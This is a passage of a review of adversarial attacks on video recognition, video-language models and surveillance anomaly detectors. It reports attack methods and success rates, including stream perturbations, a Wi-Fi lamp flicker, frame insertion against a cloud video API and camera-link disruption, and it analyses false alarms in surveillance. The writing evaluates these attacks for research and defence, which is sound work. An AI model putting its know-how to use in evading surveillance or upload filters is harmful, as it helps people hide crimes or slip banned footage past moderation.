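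The same approach works against video-language models built on public encoders. On multiple-choice questions about recognising actions, predicting them and understanding procedures, TVA changed an average of 54 per cent of VideoLLaVA's correct answers, 48 per cent of VideoChat2's and 61 per cent of LLaVA-NeXT's. A simpler attack with momentum came within about two and a half percentage points of TVA on VideoChat2 and LLaVA-NeXT. On VideoLLaVA it changed only 4 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the same attack without momentum.

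*From Pretrain to Pain* also reports tests on two commercial models, with the budget doubled to 16/255 and SigLIP, a public image encoder, as the surrogate. In action recognition, the attack succeeded on 48.8 per cent of clips for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33.3 per cent for GPT-5 mini. The companies don't publish the design of these models, so here the attacker couldn't count on sharing a backbone with the target. A comparison with random noise of the same strength would show how many answers changed because of the attack rather than the worse picture. Both models now have successors, and these rates may not apply to them.

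### A feature map from an unrelated video

*FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses no optimisation. The attacker takes any other video, finds the frame with the most movement, and uses a public video model to map which pixels in that frame contribute most to its label. They then add a faint copy of the map to every frame of the clip under attack. The other video doesn't need to resemble the clip, since one picked at random worked about as well.

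The researchers tested 100 clips from each of UCF-101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics-400 and compared FeatureFool with four attacks that query the target model. The ranges below cover the three datasets.

| Attack | Average queries | Success on C3D | Success on I3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS (patches placed by random search) | 1 | 52–62% | 53–54% |
| Adv-watermark (transparent watermark) | 346–769 | 49–58% | 55–61% |
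| PatchAttack (patches placed by reinforcement learning) | 4,625–6,524 | 52–68% | 62–71% |
| Bullet-screen comments | 3,017–5,103 | 71–76% | 70–74% |
| FeatureFool | 0 | 70–72% | 72–74% |

FeatureFool performed about as well as the bullet-screen comment attack, which did better in three of the six tests. With 100 clips, a rate near 70 per cent has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so neither attack is clearly ahead. The comparison also puts some of the rival attacks at a disadvantage. Sparse-RS normally improves its patches over many queries but was allowed only one here, and the comment attack succeeded on 72 per cent of UCF-101 clips for C3D, compared with 90.1 per cent in the paper that introduced it.

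FeatureFool's success rates in the table are for a source model with the same architecture and training dataset as the target. When the feature map came from I3D and the target was C3D, or the reverse, the success rate fell slightly, to between 64 and 68 per cent. Changing the dataset made a similarly small difference.

It is harder to tell how much of the success depends on the feature map. The reported distortion corresponds to a typical pixel change of 8 to 9.5 out of 255, about twice that of U3D's perturbations. Procedural noise with random settings fooled the same two architectures on more than 40 per cent of UCF-101 videos, so a fair test would compare the feature map with an equally strong pattern not taken from any model. Tang and colleagues also report that the method often kept video-language models from recognising harmful content.

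### Transfer compared with queries

A transfer attack needs a suitable surrogate model, while a query attack needs repeated access to the target. Both can reach similar success rates against older convolutional models. Against C3D on UCF-101, GEO-TRAP succeeded on 86.2 per cent of clips with an average of 11,490 queries, and U3D succeeded on 82.6 to 85.4 per cent without any queries. The experiments used separately trained models and counted success differently, so they can't show which attack is better, but the transfer attack is clearly an effective alternative against C3D.

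Query attacks fail when the target returns no outputs, limits the number of queries or blocks accounts that submit thousands of similar clips. Transfer attacks avoid these problems, and one prepared perturbation may work on many videos. But the attacker gets no feedback. If an attack succeeds on 70 per cent of clips, the attacker can't tell which clips are in the other 30 per cent and has no way to improve them. A query attacker can see which clips fail and keep altering them.

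Transfer results are also harder to predict, ranging from a 3 per cent loss of accuracy on Something-Something v2 to the near-total failure of detectors that share the attacker's backbone. The choice of backbone may therefore matter more than whether the target is a transformer. Gupta and colleagues' attack had little effect on transformers when it came from a convolutional surrogate, but TVA disabled detectors built on VideoMAE, which is also a transformer. If the system returns at least a label, a few queries can reduce the uncertainty, as Gupta and colleagues showed.

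The five attacks in this section were tested only in untargeted form, and a targeted version would be harder. An untargeted attack often needs only to push the features away from where they started, because almost any model that uses those features will then give the correct label a lower score. A targeted attack must push the features towards the region that the target model assigns to one particular label. The position of that region depends on the target model's final weights. A surrogate trained on other labels may not reproduce those weights, and a self-supervised backbone such as VideoMAE has no label weights.

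An untargeted transfer attack is also unlikely to produce a chosen label by chance. If it caused a 400-class model to give each wrong label equally often, it would hit the chosen one about once in 400 successes. Real errors favour similar actions, so the odds would be better for some labels and worse for others. Against I3D on UCF-101, V-BAD needed about 17 times as many queries for a targeted attack as for an untargeted one. It could use those queries to adjust the perturbation, while a transfer attacker has to find the right one without feedback from the target.

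One possible approach, which Gupta and colleagues describe for images, is to move a picture's features towards those of an example from the target class. The attacker doesn't need the target's label weights but must have examples of the class. The surrogate's features must also match the target model's closely enough for both models to place those examples in the same region.

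## Would these attacks work outside the laboratory?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers altered a stored clip and gave it directly to a model on their own computers. Someone attacking a working system first has to get the change into the system's input. They could alter a video file before uploading it, the stream between a camera and the classifier, or the scene in front of the camera.

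| Place of attack | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker can change | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded file | An account that can submit videos | Any pixel, with no time pressure | The service may compress, resize and sample the file |
| Video stream | Control of the connection, or malware that alters the pictures | Any pixel, but only as the footage arrives | The footage and the clip boundaries are unknown in advance |
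| Scene | A position in view of the camera, or control of a lamp or object there | Only light, objects and movement | Every change passes through the lens, sensor and software |

*Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018) assumes that an attacker targeting the video stream either intercepts the connection or has already installed malware that changes the frames before classification. The perturbation is useless until one of these ordinary break-ins succeeds. Changing the scene in front of the camera requires no break-in but gives the attacker the least control over what the model receives.

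### Uploaded files and commercial services

*Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos* (Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran, 2017) describes a March 2017 test of a Google service that labels the contents of a video. The researchers knew nothing about the service's model. They inserted a picture of a car, a building, a plate of food or a laptop into three sample videos from the service's website, once every two seconds (one frame in 50 at 25 frames a second). In all 12 combinations of video and picture, the highest-confidence label described the inserted picture. For example, the service labelled a wildlife video "Audi" with 98 per cent confidence. When the researchers inserted a picture every second, the labels for the individual shots changed too.

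A follow-up, *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2017), found that the attack worked because the service labelled a video using only the first frame of each second. An attacker who replaced each of those frames with a picture therefore replaced everything the service processed. The classifier correctly labelled the frames it received, and the weakness was the predictable sampling. If the service had chosen a random frame from each second, it would have picked the inserted picture about once in 25 seconds.

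The inserted pictures would exceed every perturbation budget used so far, because they replace almost every pixel in a frame. Hosseini and colleagues argue that viewers wouldn't recognise them, since people need about 50 milliseconds to take in an image and a frame at 25 frames a second lasts 40. Viewers might still notice a flash every second. The service may also have changed its sampling since 2017.

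More recent tests on commercial services involve video-language models. *CAVALRY-V* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to produce a perturbation for any video in a single pass, using a small open model as the surrogate. With a budget of 16/255, the average score on questions about videos fell by 13 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash (from 1.59 to 1.39) and by 10 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini (from 1.88 to 1.70), so both models kept most of their performance. The attack worked best on questions that depend on the picture. In one example, a model mistook a Mercedes for a Fiat but still described non-Newtonian fluids correctly, which it could probably do from general knowledge.

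Even these modest drops are uncertain. The commercial models' scores in one category of questions change only in steps of 0.25, which suggests that the category had four questions. An older attack in the same test lowered the scores of the five open models by 0.01 or 0.02 but lowered Gemini's by 0.11. Part of Gemini's decline may therefore be due to chance or a slightly poorer picture. *From Pretrain to Pain*, described earlier, tested commercial models on at most 100 videos per task and counted changed answers instead of averaging scores.

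Small samples are also a problem in tests on image services. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that its transfer attack beat rival attacks by at least 5 per cent on Baidu's cloud image recogniser. The test used 60 images, so a lead of five percentage points would be a difference of three images.

### How long would the queries take on a live camera?

All the tests on services used files that the researchers submitted when they liked. A live camera limits how quickly an attacker can make queries. At 25 frames a second, a 32-frame clip takes 1.28 seconds to record. If the system classifies one clip after another, then at V-BAD's average query counts for I3D on UCF-101, an untargeted and a targeted attack would respectively take

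3,642 × 1.28 seconds ≈ 1.3 hours, and

60,687 × 1.28 seconds ≈ 21.6 hours.

Many systems classify overlapping clips, so they produce results more often. With a new result every eight frames, collecting the same numbers of results would take about 19 minutes and 5.4 hours. But successive clips would share 24 of their 32 frames, so an attacker would learn much less about a new perturbation from each result.

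Even these times depend on the attacker being able to submit the same clip repeatedly, as V-BAD does. In live footage, people move and the light changes. If the score for "running" drifted by one percentage point between two clips while the attacker's test change altered it by a hundredth of a point, the attacker would be measuring almost nothing but the drift. Someone who controls the stream could avoid this by looping one recording, but the loop would be on the operators' screens for more than an hour. Someone acting in front of the camera can't repeat a movement exactly or set millions of pixel values.

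The attacker must also see the system's output. A surveillance system normally sends its alerts to the operator, so an outsider might at best notice a reaction, such as a guard arriving. That is less information than even a label-only attack requires. An attacker who can see the output still risks discovery, which *TenAd* (2025) gives as a reason to design video attacks with fewer queries.

Gupta and colleagues' transferred perturbations would suit a live camera better, since they got most of their benefit from ten queries, which would take 13 seconds. But they too relied on repeated access to the same clip.

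Access to a copy of the system removes the time limit. An attacker might buy the same product, download the same public model or open an account with the company that supplies it, then submit clips as fast as the copy accepts them. At an illustrative rate of 100 clips a second, 60,687 queries would take about ten minutes, and the operators of the real system would see none of them. If the attacker can also read the model's parameters, the attack becomes white-box and needs no queries.

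Even with a copy, the attacker doesn't know what the camera will record. V-BAD's perturbation is designed for one known clip, so an attack on live footage needs a perturbation prepared in advance that works on unseen footage, no matter when the system starts a clip.

### A perturbation for continuous streams

Li and colleagues designed such a perturbation for a stream that the attacker can alter digitally. The attack is white-box, and the attacker also has the training data. They attacked C3D, which classifies 16 frames at a time.

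The researchers first measured how much the clip boundaries matter. They used a standard white-box attack to compute perturbations for the same frame at different positions in a clip. When the frame was fifth in one clip and ninth in another, the two perturbations had an average correlation of only 0.39, where 1 would mean the same pattern. An attacker who guesses the boundaries wrong therefore adds a rather different pattern from the one needed.

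Their solution is a sequence of 16 perturbation frames, p₁ to p₁₆, which the attacker adds to the stream over and over. If the system starts a clip one frame late, it receives p₂ to p₁₆ followed by p₁. A generator network produces the sequence, and the researchers trained it so that all 16 possible starting points work. They also wanted the attack to hide one chosen action and leave the others alone. The training minimises

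λ Σ −log[1 − Q(x + p)] + Σ −log Q(x + p),

where Q is the probability that the model gives to the correct label and p is the sequence with any of its starting points. The first sum covers clips of the chosen action, the second covers all other clips, and λ sets the balance between them. If Q for a clip of the chosen action falls from 0.9 to 0.1, its term in the first sum falls from 2.3 to 0.1. The second sum stays small only if the model continues to recognise the other actions.

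The table gives averages over all possible clip boundaries. The ordinary version is one that the researchers trained for a single alignment.

| Action to hide | Missed, ordinary version | Missed, version for any alignment | Other actions still correct, version for any alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying lipstick (UCF-101) | 68.3% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| Sliding hand right (Jester) | 52.4% | 85.1% | 81.0% |

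Another passage of the paper swaps the last two figures for lipstick, but both are above 80 per cent. When the training left out the part that protects other actions, a well-aligned perturbation hid about as many of the lipstick clips (84.0 per cent), but only 45.2 per cent of the other clips kept their correct labels.

The attack was less stealthy when the chosen action was "shaking hand", which resembles no other gesture in Jester. It caused C3D to mislabel 79.0 per cent of these clips, but the paper appears to report that only 57.8 per cent of other gestures kept their correct labels. An operator would probably notice so many errors. The success rates also count every mislabelled clip, including those C3D would have got wrong anyway. Without the attack, C3D's accuracy was 96.1 per cent on UCF-101 and 90.0 per cent on Jester, so ordinary errors could account for a noticeable part of the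 Jester results.

The researchers also tried repeating a single perturbation frame throughout the stream, which makes alignment irrelevant. This worked about as well for "lipstick" and "sliding hand", but hid only 70.9 per cent of the "shaking hand" clips. *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations against Real-time Video Classification Systems* (2019), the conference version of the work, reports that the single frame tends to produce the label of the most similar action. A gesture that does not closely resemble another is therefore harder to hide.

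A success rate for clips doesn't show how often a whole event would go unnoticed. At 25 frames a second, a 16-frame clip lasts 0.64 seconds, so a five-second action spans about eight clips. If each had an independent 84 per cent chance of being missed, the system would miss all eight only 25 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because clips of the same action look alike and the attack is likely to succeed or fail on them together. Li and colleagues also describe systems that smooth scores over successive clips, which might not raise an alert if they recognised only one clip.

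Li and colleagues expected a black-box version to be possible through transfer, but left it to future work. The closest result is Xie and colleagues' U3D noise, which also needs no alignment and transferred from C3D to I3D. Someone who could already write to the stream would therefore have a plausible black-box attack, at least against these older convolutional models.

### An attack with a flickering lamp

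*Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2021) presents an attack that uses the light in a room. In each frame, the attack adds one amount of red, one of green and one of blue to every pixel. The I3D model in these tests took 90 frames at a time, so the perturbation consists of 270 numbers, compared with 13.5 million pixel values in the clip.

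The attack is white-box and uses I3D's gradients to choose the 270 numbers. It also penalises the size of the colour changes (thickness) and how abruptly they vary from frame to frame (roughness), because both make the flicker visible. Reducing roughness can do more to hide the flicker than reducing thickness. In a juggling video, the researchers judged a smoother flicker with an average change of 7.5 per cent of the brightness range less noticeable than a rougher one with an average change of 3 per cent.

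When tailored to each video, the perturbation fooled I3D every time with an average change of only 1 per cent. A universal flicker, which the attacker prepares once for all videos, has to be much stronger. The table compares the universal flicker with the most effective of three kinds of random flicker on Kinetics-400 videos.

| Largest allowed change in brightness | Random flicker | Universal flicker |
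|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.2% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 23.6% | 58.4% |
| 15% | 34.2% | 78.1% |
| 20% | 48.0% | 93.0% |

A change of 20 per cent is 51 steps out of 255, more than six times the common limit of 8/255. Unoptimised flicker this strong fooled the model on almost half of the videos.

The universal flicker in the table starts at the same moment as the clip. A version that can start at any moment succeeded on 83.1 per cent of videos, with an average change of 18 per cent. These figures all come from tests in which the researchers added the colours digitally to stored videos.

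For the physical demonstration, they controlled a coloured LED bulb over Wi-Fi while a person performed actions in front of a camera. A bulb can't produce negative light, so they set its normal brightness to about half its maximum and varied it in both directions. They also corrected for the different colour responses of the bulb and the camera, and kept the changes smooth because the bulb takes time to brighten and dim. In one version of the attack, they filmed the scene beforehand and computed a flicker for it. When they played this flicker during a similar scene, I3D changed its label from "ironing" to "drawing". After the flicker stopped, the label returned to "ironing", with a delay while the model's 90-frame memory refilled.

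The other version used a universal flicker and needed no knowledge of the scene, but people in the room could see it. Pony and colleagues' videos of both versions show that a lamp can fool an action recogniser, but they give no success rate over repeated trials, so it is unclear how often the attack would work.

A black-box version might work through transfer, in which a flicker computed on one model is used against another. In digital tests with the 20 per cent limit, a flicker computed on a model called R(2+1)D fooled another, R3D, on 74.6 per cent of videos. Random flicker fooled it on 57.6 per cent, 17 percentage points fewer. With the limit at 5 per cent, the computed flicker did little better than random flicker for some pairs of models. For example, a flicker computed on R(2+1)D fooled a third model, MC3, on 18.4 per cent of videos, while random flicker fooled it on 17.4 per cent.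 All three models are 18-layer convolutional networks trained on the same data, which should make transfer easier.

The lamp attack is the only one covered so far that researchers carried out in front of a camera, and it used the target model's gradients. None of the work described here demonstrates a physical black-box attack on action recognition, though one may exist elsewhere.

### What weakens a perturbation on its way to the model

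Video compression saves space by discarding fine detail and by storing mainly what changes from one frame to the next. Faint adversarial noise is fine detail, and noise that differs in every frame also makes the video harder to compress. Hosseini and colleagues argue that compression would probably filter out such noise, though they didn't measure the effect, and this is one reason they inserted whole pictures instead. Large patches and changes in overall lighting should survive better, since neither depends on fine detail.

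Resizing has a similar effect. Shrinking a picture from 1,080 to 224 pixels in height combines roughly 23 original pixels into each new one. If an attacker randomly raises or lowers each pixel by 8 brightness steps, simple averaging reduces the typical change to less than 2, but if the attacker raises all 23 pixels by 8, the average also rises by 8. An attacker who knows the final size can design a coarser pattern that survives, but one who doesn't may lose most of the perturbation.

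*BadWorld* (2026) gives some indirect evidence. It attacked world models, which generate video of how a scene might develop, and resized the altered pictures to move them between two models with different input sizes. In one direction, a measure of picture quality fell from 0.553 to 0.515, while in the other it fell only from 0.659 to 0.645. The paper attributes the weaker result to resizing. That is plausible, but the pictures were resized in both directions, and the two models also differ in other ways. Testing one model with and without resizing would show whether resizing weakens the attack.

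Frame sampling can skip the frames an attacker has altered, and video-language models sample in different ways, for example at regular intervals or when the scene changes. The attack by Zhang, Hu and colleagues avoids this problem by altering every frame. But sampling can help an attacker who knows the pattern, as it did with Google's service.

Of these obstacles, only the effect of unknown clip boundaries has been clearly measured on action recognition. For the lipstick clips, the ordinary perturbation succeeded 84.5 per cent of the time when aligned and 68.3 per cent on average over all alignments. A perturbation designed to work at any alignment recovered almost all of the loss.

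Viewpoint and lighting also affect physical attacks. A printed pattern looks smaller from a distance and distorted from the side, whereas a lamp's flicker has no pattern within the frame to distort. But the flicker's effect depends on how much other light is in the scene. If the lamp supplies a fifth of the light at its normal half brightness, switching it off or doubling its output would change the total by 20 per cent. If the camera records brightness in proportion to light, a mid-grey wall would then change by about 10 per cent of the brightness range. In the digital tests, limiting the change to 10 per cent cut the success rate from 93.0 to 58.4 per cent.

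Dark surfaces would change even less, because a change in lighting scales the brightness of a surface, while the digital attack adds the same amount everywhere. A black jacket recorded at a tenth of the range would change by only 2 per cent. Many cameras also adjust their exposure automatically, which could cancel slow changes. The digital success rates are therefore probably too high for most real rooms, but only repeated physical trials could show by how much.

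### Why success rates differ so much between studies

Part of the variation in published success rates comes from the perturbation budget. *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (2025) shows how large this effect can be. It reports the success of one attack on three video-language models as the budget ε grows:

| Target model | ε = 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
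| Chat-UniVi | 13.0% | 22.8% | 32.4% | 48.4% | 61.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 8.1% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 45.5% | 58.4% |
| Video-LLaMA | 26.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% | 74.9% | 84.2% |

Doubling the perturbation limit from 8 to 16 steps raised the success rate by 16 to 21 percentage points. *From Pretrain to Pain* made the same change when it moved from open models to commercial ones, so its results don't establish which kind is more resistant. The lamp attack has a higher limit of 51 steps, but it allows only one colour change per frame, so its limit isn't directly comparable with that of an ordinary perturbation.

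The results also may not apply to newer models. The stream and lamp experiments used only convolutional models, and the services tested in 2017 and 2025 have newer competitors or successors. There are no results for a lamp attack on a current video transformer. The success rate could be lower because newer models are more accurate, but it could also be just as high, since accuracy on normal videos doesn't guarantee resistance to flicker.

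Gupta and colleagues trace the unrealistic assumptions described earlier to the field's roots in image research. An image researcher can reasonably assume that the picture stays the same over thousands of queries, but a camera's view changes as soon as someone in the scene moves.

### Would a real attacker use these methods?

Someone who wants to defeat a camera can cover it, turn it away, wear a mask or stay out of view, all without a surrogate model or any queries. An intruder who already controls the video stream can replay footage of an empty corridor, which would fool the people watching as well as the classifier, whereas a perturbation fools only the classifier. Critics therefore object that researchers are studying attacks that few criminals would choose. The experiments give this objection some support, since the clearest success against a commercial service needed only pictures of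 everyday objects, and random flicker succeeded about half as often as the optimised version.

Simple methods can be easier to notice, though. A covered lens produces a blank picture, and an operator may send someone to look. Li and colleagues give the example of a shoplifter who wants to hide one action. A perturbation that disrupted every label might make innocent customers look like thieves and set off alarms, so the researchers tried to preserve the other labels. Preserving them could matter where software monitors many cameras and people respond only to alerts. But replaying old footage would also avoid alerts and needs the same access to the stream. The perturbation has an advantage only if someone would notice that the real activity is missing from the replayed footage.

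These attacks are a more realistic threat to platforms that filter uploaded videos. Unlike a burglar, a person uploading banned footage needs it to stay recognisable to viewers while the filter misses it. The uploader also controls the file, has plenty of time and can often see whether the platform accepts it. Hosseini and colleagues name evading such filters as a possible use of their attack. However, cropping or mirroring the video might be enough, so a fair assessment would compare perturbations with these simpler edits.

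Another argument for the research is that tests that search for the worst case can reveal weaknesses that also cause ordinary failures, with no attacker involved. The lamp experiments are a good example, because faulty lights flicker too. Even at the 5 per cent limit, random flicker made I3D mislabel up to 12 per cent of the videos it had labelled correctly.

The worst case is still a poor guide to how often ordinary failures happen. The U3D tests showed that a tuned pattern can succeed far more often than independent noise within the same limit. The adversarial experiments are a good reason for a care home to test its system under failing lamps, but it would have to run that test to learn how often the system will miss a fall.

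## What could a wrong label do in a surveillance system?

A wrong label does harm when it changes what people do. It can send police to an innocent person, or leave a fight or a fall without any response. In most systems, at least one person checks the software's output before anyone responds. That person can stop a false alarm but will rarely find an event the software missed.

### From the camera to the response

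The camera sends its video to a recorder or server, where software selects frames, shrinks them and cuts the stream into clips. Some systems also blur faces or bodies at this stage. The classifier gives each clip a score, and the system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Someone at the supplier or in a control room then looks at the clip and either cancels the alarm or passes it on to guards, nurses or police.

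If a fight scores 0.9 and the alarm threshold is 0.6, an attacker can prevent the alarm by bringing the score below 0.6, even if "fighting" is still the most likely label. Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, point out that many studies of video anomaly detection give operators no basis for choosing a threshold. These studies report the AUC, which is the probability that a detector scores a random abnormal frame above a random normal one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but the AUC doesn't show how many alarms a control room would get at a given threshold.

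A person who reviews a false alarm can see that the "fight" is two friends hugging. But when the software misses an event, there is no alarm to review, and the miss may never be discovered unless somebody happens to be watching that camera or a victim calls for help. An operator's own records will therefore tend to show many false alarms and few missed events, whatever the true numbers.

### What the systems look for

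France has run one of the largest public trials of software that flags events in camera footage. A 2023 law, passed for the Paris Olympics, allowed the software to flag eight kinds of event, including falls, abandoned objects, intrusions into closed areas and dangerous crowding. The law prohibited facial recognition and required that people make every decision about how to respond. The official evaluation committee, chaired by Christian Vigouroux, reported in early 2025 that the results varied greatly with the type of event and the location. The software did fairly well on intrusions and on people or vehicles going the wrong way, had mixed results on crowd density, and did poorly on falls and abandoned objects.

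This pattern makes sense, because software can detect an intrusion by checking whether a person has crossed a line in the picture, but to detect a fall it has to distinguish someone who has collapsed from someone who is sitting down or tying a shoe. The committee judged ordinary performance and did not test attacks.

Video-language models could in principle look for any event that an operator can describe. *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (2025) tested small models of this kind without training them for the task. It concludes that they are promising for simple tasks such as detecting fights but not reliable enough for complex surveillance without human supervision. Privacy filters made them slightly less accurate. The most disruptive filter replaced each person's whole body with a generated one, which looked inconsistent from frame to frame.

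### A thousand cameras and five real events

Even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a city has 1,000 cameras and its software classifies one clip from each camera every 10 seconds. That makes 8,640 clips per camera per day. The software raises a false alarm on 0.01 per cent of uneventful clips and detects 80 per cent of real events, of which there are five a day. The daily totals are

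1,000 × 8,640 × 0.0001 = 864 false alarms, and

5 × 0.8 = 4 true alarms.

The software is right about 99.99 per cent of uneventful clips, yet only one alarm in 217 is real, because it checks 8.64 million uneventful clips a day and only five that show a real event. The control room gets an alarm about every 100 seconds. If each takes a minute to check, checking them all takes more than 14 hours a day. Staff who correctly dismiss 99 per cent of the false alarms would still send someone out to about nine of them a day, compared with at most four real events.

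Staff who see hundreds of false alarms for every real one may also stop looking carefully. Weapon scanners at the entrances of 27 Baltimore City schools, though not cameras, show how many false alarms staff can face. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, the scanners process 14,000 entries each morning and raise an alert for about 30 per cent, nearly all for items such as laptops and cans. That is roughly 156 alerts per school per morning. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and a single BB gun in the next. These figures don't show whether staff became less careful.

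A supplier can reduce alarms by requiring two successive clips to agree. This would cut the 864 false alarms to about one every 12 days if errors were independent, but they rarely are. A flapping banner that looks like a fight in one clip will probably look like one in the next. The rule would also miss events that fall within a single clip.

### What an attack would change

An attacker could try to lower the detection rate or raise the number of false alarms. The table shows the effect of each on the same 1,000 cameras. The last row assumes that staff respond to the extra false alarms by raising the threshold, and that this cuts the detection rate to 50 per cent.

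| Situation | False alarms per day | Real events detected | Real events missed | Alarms per real event detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 864 | 4 | 1 | 217 |
| Detection falls to 20% | 864 | 1 | 4 | 865 |
| False-alarm rate rises to 0.1% | 8,640 | 4 | 1 | 2,161 |
| Staff then raise the threshold | 864 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 347 |

An attack that lowers the detection rate is harder to notice than one that causes false alarms, because the total number of alarms falls only from 868 to 865, well within normal variation. A flood of false alarms is obvious, though staff may mistake it for a technical fault. It does the most harm if staff respond by ignoring alarms or raising the threshold, because they then miss more real events even after the attack stops.

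Few attackers could affect 1,000 cameras at once, and few would need to. A burglar, for example, cares about the cameras along one route. If someone made ten cameras raise an alarm on every clip, the control room would receive 3,600 extra alarms an hour on top of its usual 36. Operators would probably mute those ten cameras, which may be what the burglar wants. An attacker using a perturbation would still have to get it into the live footage.

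### Attacks on video anomaly detectors

Many anomaly detectors learn what normal footage looks like and then predict each new frame from the ones before it. If the prediction is poor, the detector treats the frame as abnormal. It usually measures the match with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which for brightness values between 0 and 1 is

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / mean squared error).

The PSNR falls as the mean squared error rises, from 30 at an error of 0.001 to 20 at an error of 0.01. A sudden drop in the PSNR therefore suggests that something unexpected has happened.

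An attacker can target a video anomaly detector without any queries or surrogate model. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks Against Video Anomaly Detection Systems*, Mumcu, Doshi and Yilmaz (2022) interfered with the wireless connection of a consumer security camera, which made the video slow down, freeze, lose resolution, and then play fast to catch up. They imitated these effects in two public datasets and ran three detectors on the altered videos.

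A disruption of 500 frames, or about 17 seconds, lowered the AUC by 0.12 to 0.18. The largest drop was from 0.728 to 0.55, which is close to random guessing. Slow and fast playback produce motion that the detectors can't predict, so they raise false alarms. A frozen picture suppresses alarms, because a frame identical to the last one is easy to predict. In one test video, the researchers extended the freeze to cover the abnormal event, which removed the drop in PSNR that had revealed it.

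A much smaller disruption, repeating one frame in every ten, also lowered the AUC of two detectors, from 0.85 to 0.81 and from 0.885 to 0.831. The researchers consider these repeats too brief for people to notice. For this version of the attack, the attacker must be able to alter the transmitted video directly.

Freezing the video is closer to sabotaging the camera than to the perturbations in other experiments. It removes the event from the footage, so a guard watching it would miss the event too. It should also be easy to detect, since software can check whether the picture has stopped changing. The false alarms may be the more practical finding, because a poor wireless connection could cause them without an attacker.

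Perturbations can do far more damage to an anomaly detector if the attacker has its parameters. *FrameShield* (Nafez, Vasei and colleagues, 2025), which mainly proposes a defence, reports white-box attacks on seven existing detectors. On UCF-Crime, their AUCs fell from 81–88 per cent to 0–12 per cent. AUCs this far below 50 per cent mean that the detectors now ranked normal frames as more suspicious than abnormal ones. The attack was designed to do this by raising the scores of normal frames and lowering those of abnormal ones, so the attacker had to know which frames were which, though someone hiding their own crime would know that roughly.

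The perturbation budget was 0.5/255, half of one brightness step. Saving the video in an ordinary file would round the changes away, as with V-BAD's test changes. The result shows how sensitive these detectors are, but it doesn't show that the attack would work on a real camera system.

To hide an event, an attacker must also lower the score of every suspicious part. Many detectors learn from whole videos labelled only as normal or abnormal, and score each video by its highest-scoring segment. An attack that lowers only that score leaves the other segments almost unchanged. In a separate test on the abnormal UCF-Crime videos, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, such an attack left one detector with an AUC of 51.2 per cent, while attacking every frame's score reduced the AUC to zero.

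The same paper also tested white-box attacks on two systems that first describe the video in words and then look for anomalies in the description. The attacks pushed descriptions of normal videos towards a car accident and descriptions of abnormal ones towards "everything goes normal". On UCF-Crime, the AUC fell from 88.9 to 14.2 per cent for Holmes-VAU and from 80.3 to 18.7 per cent for LAVAD.

Nafez and colleagues ran black-box attacks only against their own defended model, so their results don't show how well such attacks would work on the undefended detectors. The closest black-box evidence comes from tests of the U3D noise described earlier, which changed two classifiers' predictions on most UCF-Crime videos. That count includes videos whose label changed from one crime to another, which might still raise an alarm.

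### How often do the models fail without an attacker?

The detectors' AUCs before the attack should also be interpreted with caution. When Nafez and colleagues tested the same seven detectors on only the UCF-Crime videos that contained an anomaly, the AUCs were between 60 and 69 per cent. The detectors were good at telling an abnormal video from a normal one but much worse at finding when the event happened, which an operator needs to know to respond during a fight.

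The March 2026 test by Yao and colleagues measured alarm decisions directly. They cut the footage of two surveillance datasets, ShanghaiTech and CHAD, into one- to three-second clips and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite whether each showed abnormal human behaviour. They reported precision, the share of alarms that were correct, and recall, the share of abnormal clips that raised an alarm. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low.

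| Dataset, with the best-scoring instruction | Clip length | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech, no list of events | 3 s | 82.35% | 17.78% | 0.29 |
| ShanghaiTech, with a list of events | 3 s | 81.16% | 53.33% | 0.64 |
| CHAD, no list of events | 2 s | 92.88% | 14.99% | 0.26 |
| CHAD, with a list of events | 2 s | 90.23% | 33.59% | 0.48 |

The model usually answered "normal" unless the instruction listed the events to look for, such as fighting or theft. With several instructions, it made no false alarms but detected fewer than 5 per cent of the abnormal clips. The dataset's creators supplied the list, so it covered the events in the test, but a real operator can't list every emergency in advance.

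The recall is low partly because the researchers treated a clip as abnormal if even one frame was, and a person could easily miss an event that lasts a single frame. An event can also span several clips, which gives the model more than one chance to raise an alarm. But the precision would be lower on a city's cameras, because abnormal clips are much rarer there. If half of the CHAD clips were abnormal, a precision of 90.23 per cent and a recall of 33.59 per cent would imply a false-alarm rate of about 3.6 per cent. At that rate, the 1,000 cameras in the example above would produce about 314,000 false alarms a day.

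The test is also weaker evidence about multimodal models in general than the paper's title suggests, because only Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025, classified the clips. Labels in the results such as "GPT instant medium" and "Gemini pro short" refer to the models that wrote the instructions. If the researchers kept Google's default setting of one frame per second, Flash Lite received at most a few frames of each clip and could hardly have followed the movement.

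### The false gun alarm at Kenwood High School

The best-documented recent example of harm from a false alarm involved neither action recognition nor an attacker. Baltimore County's public schools use software from a company called Omnilert that looks for guns in frames from their security cameras. On 20 October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School who was holding a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) gave this timeline:

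| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
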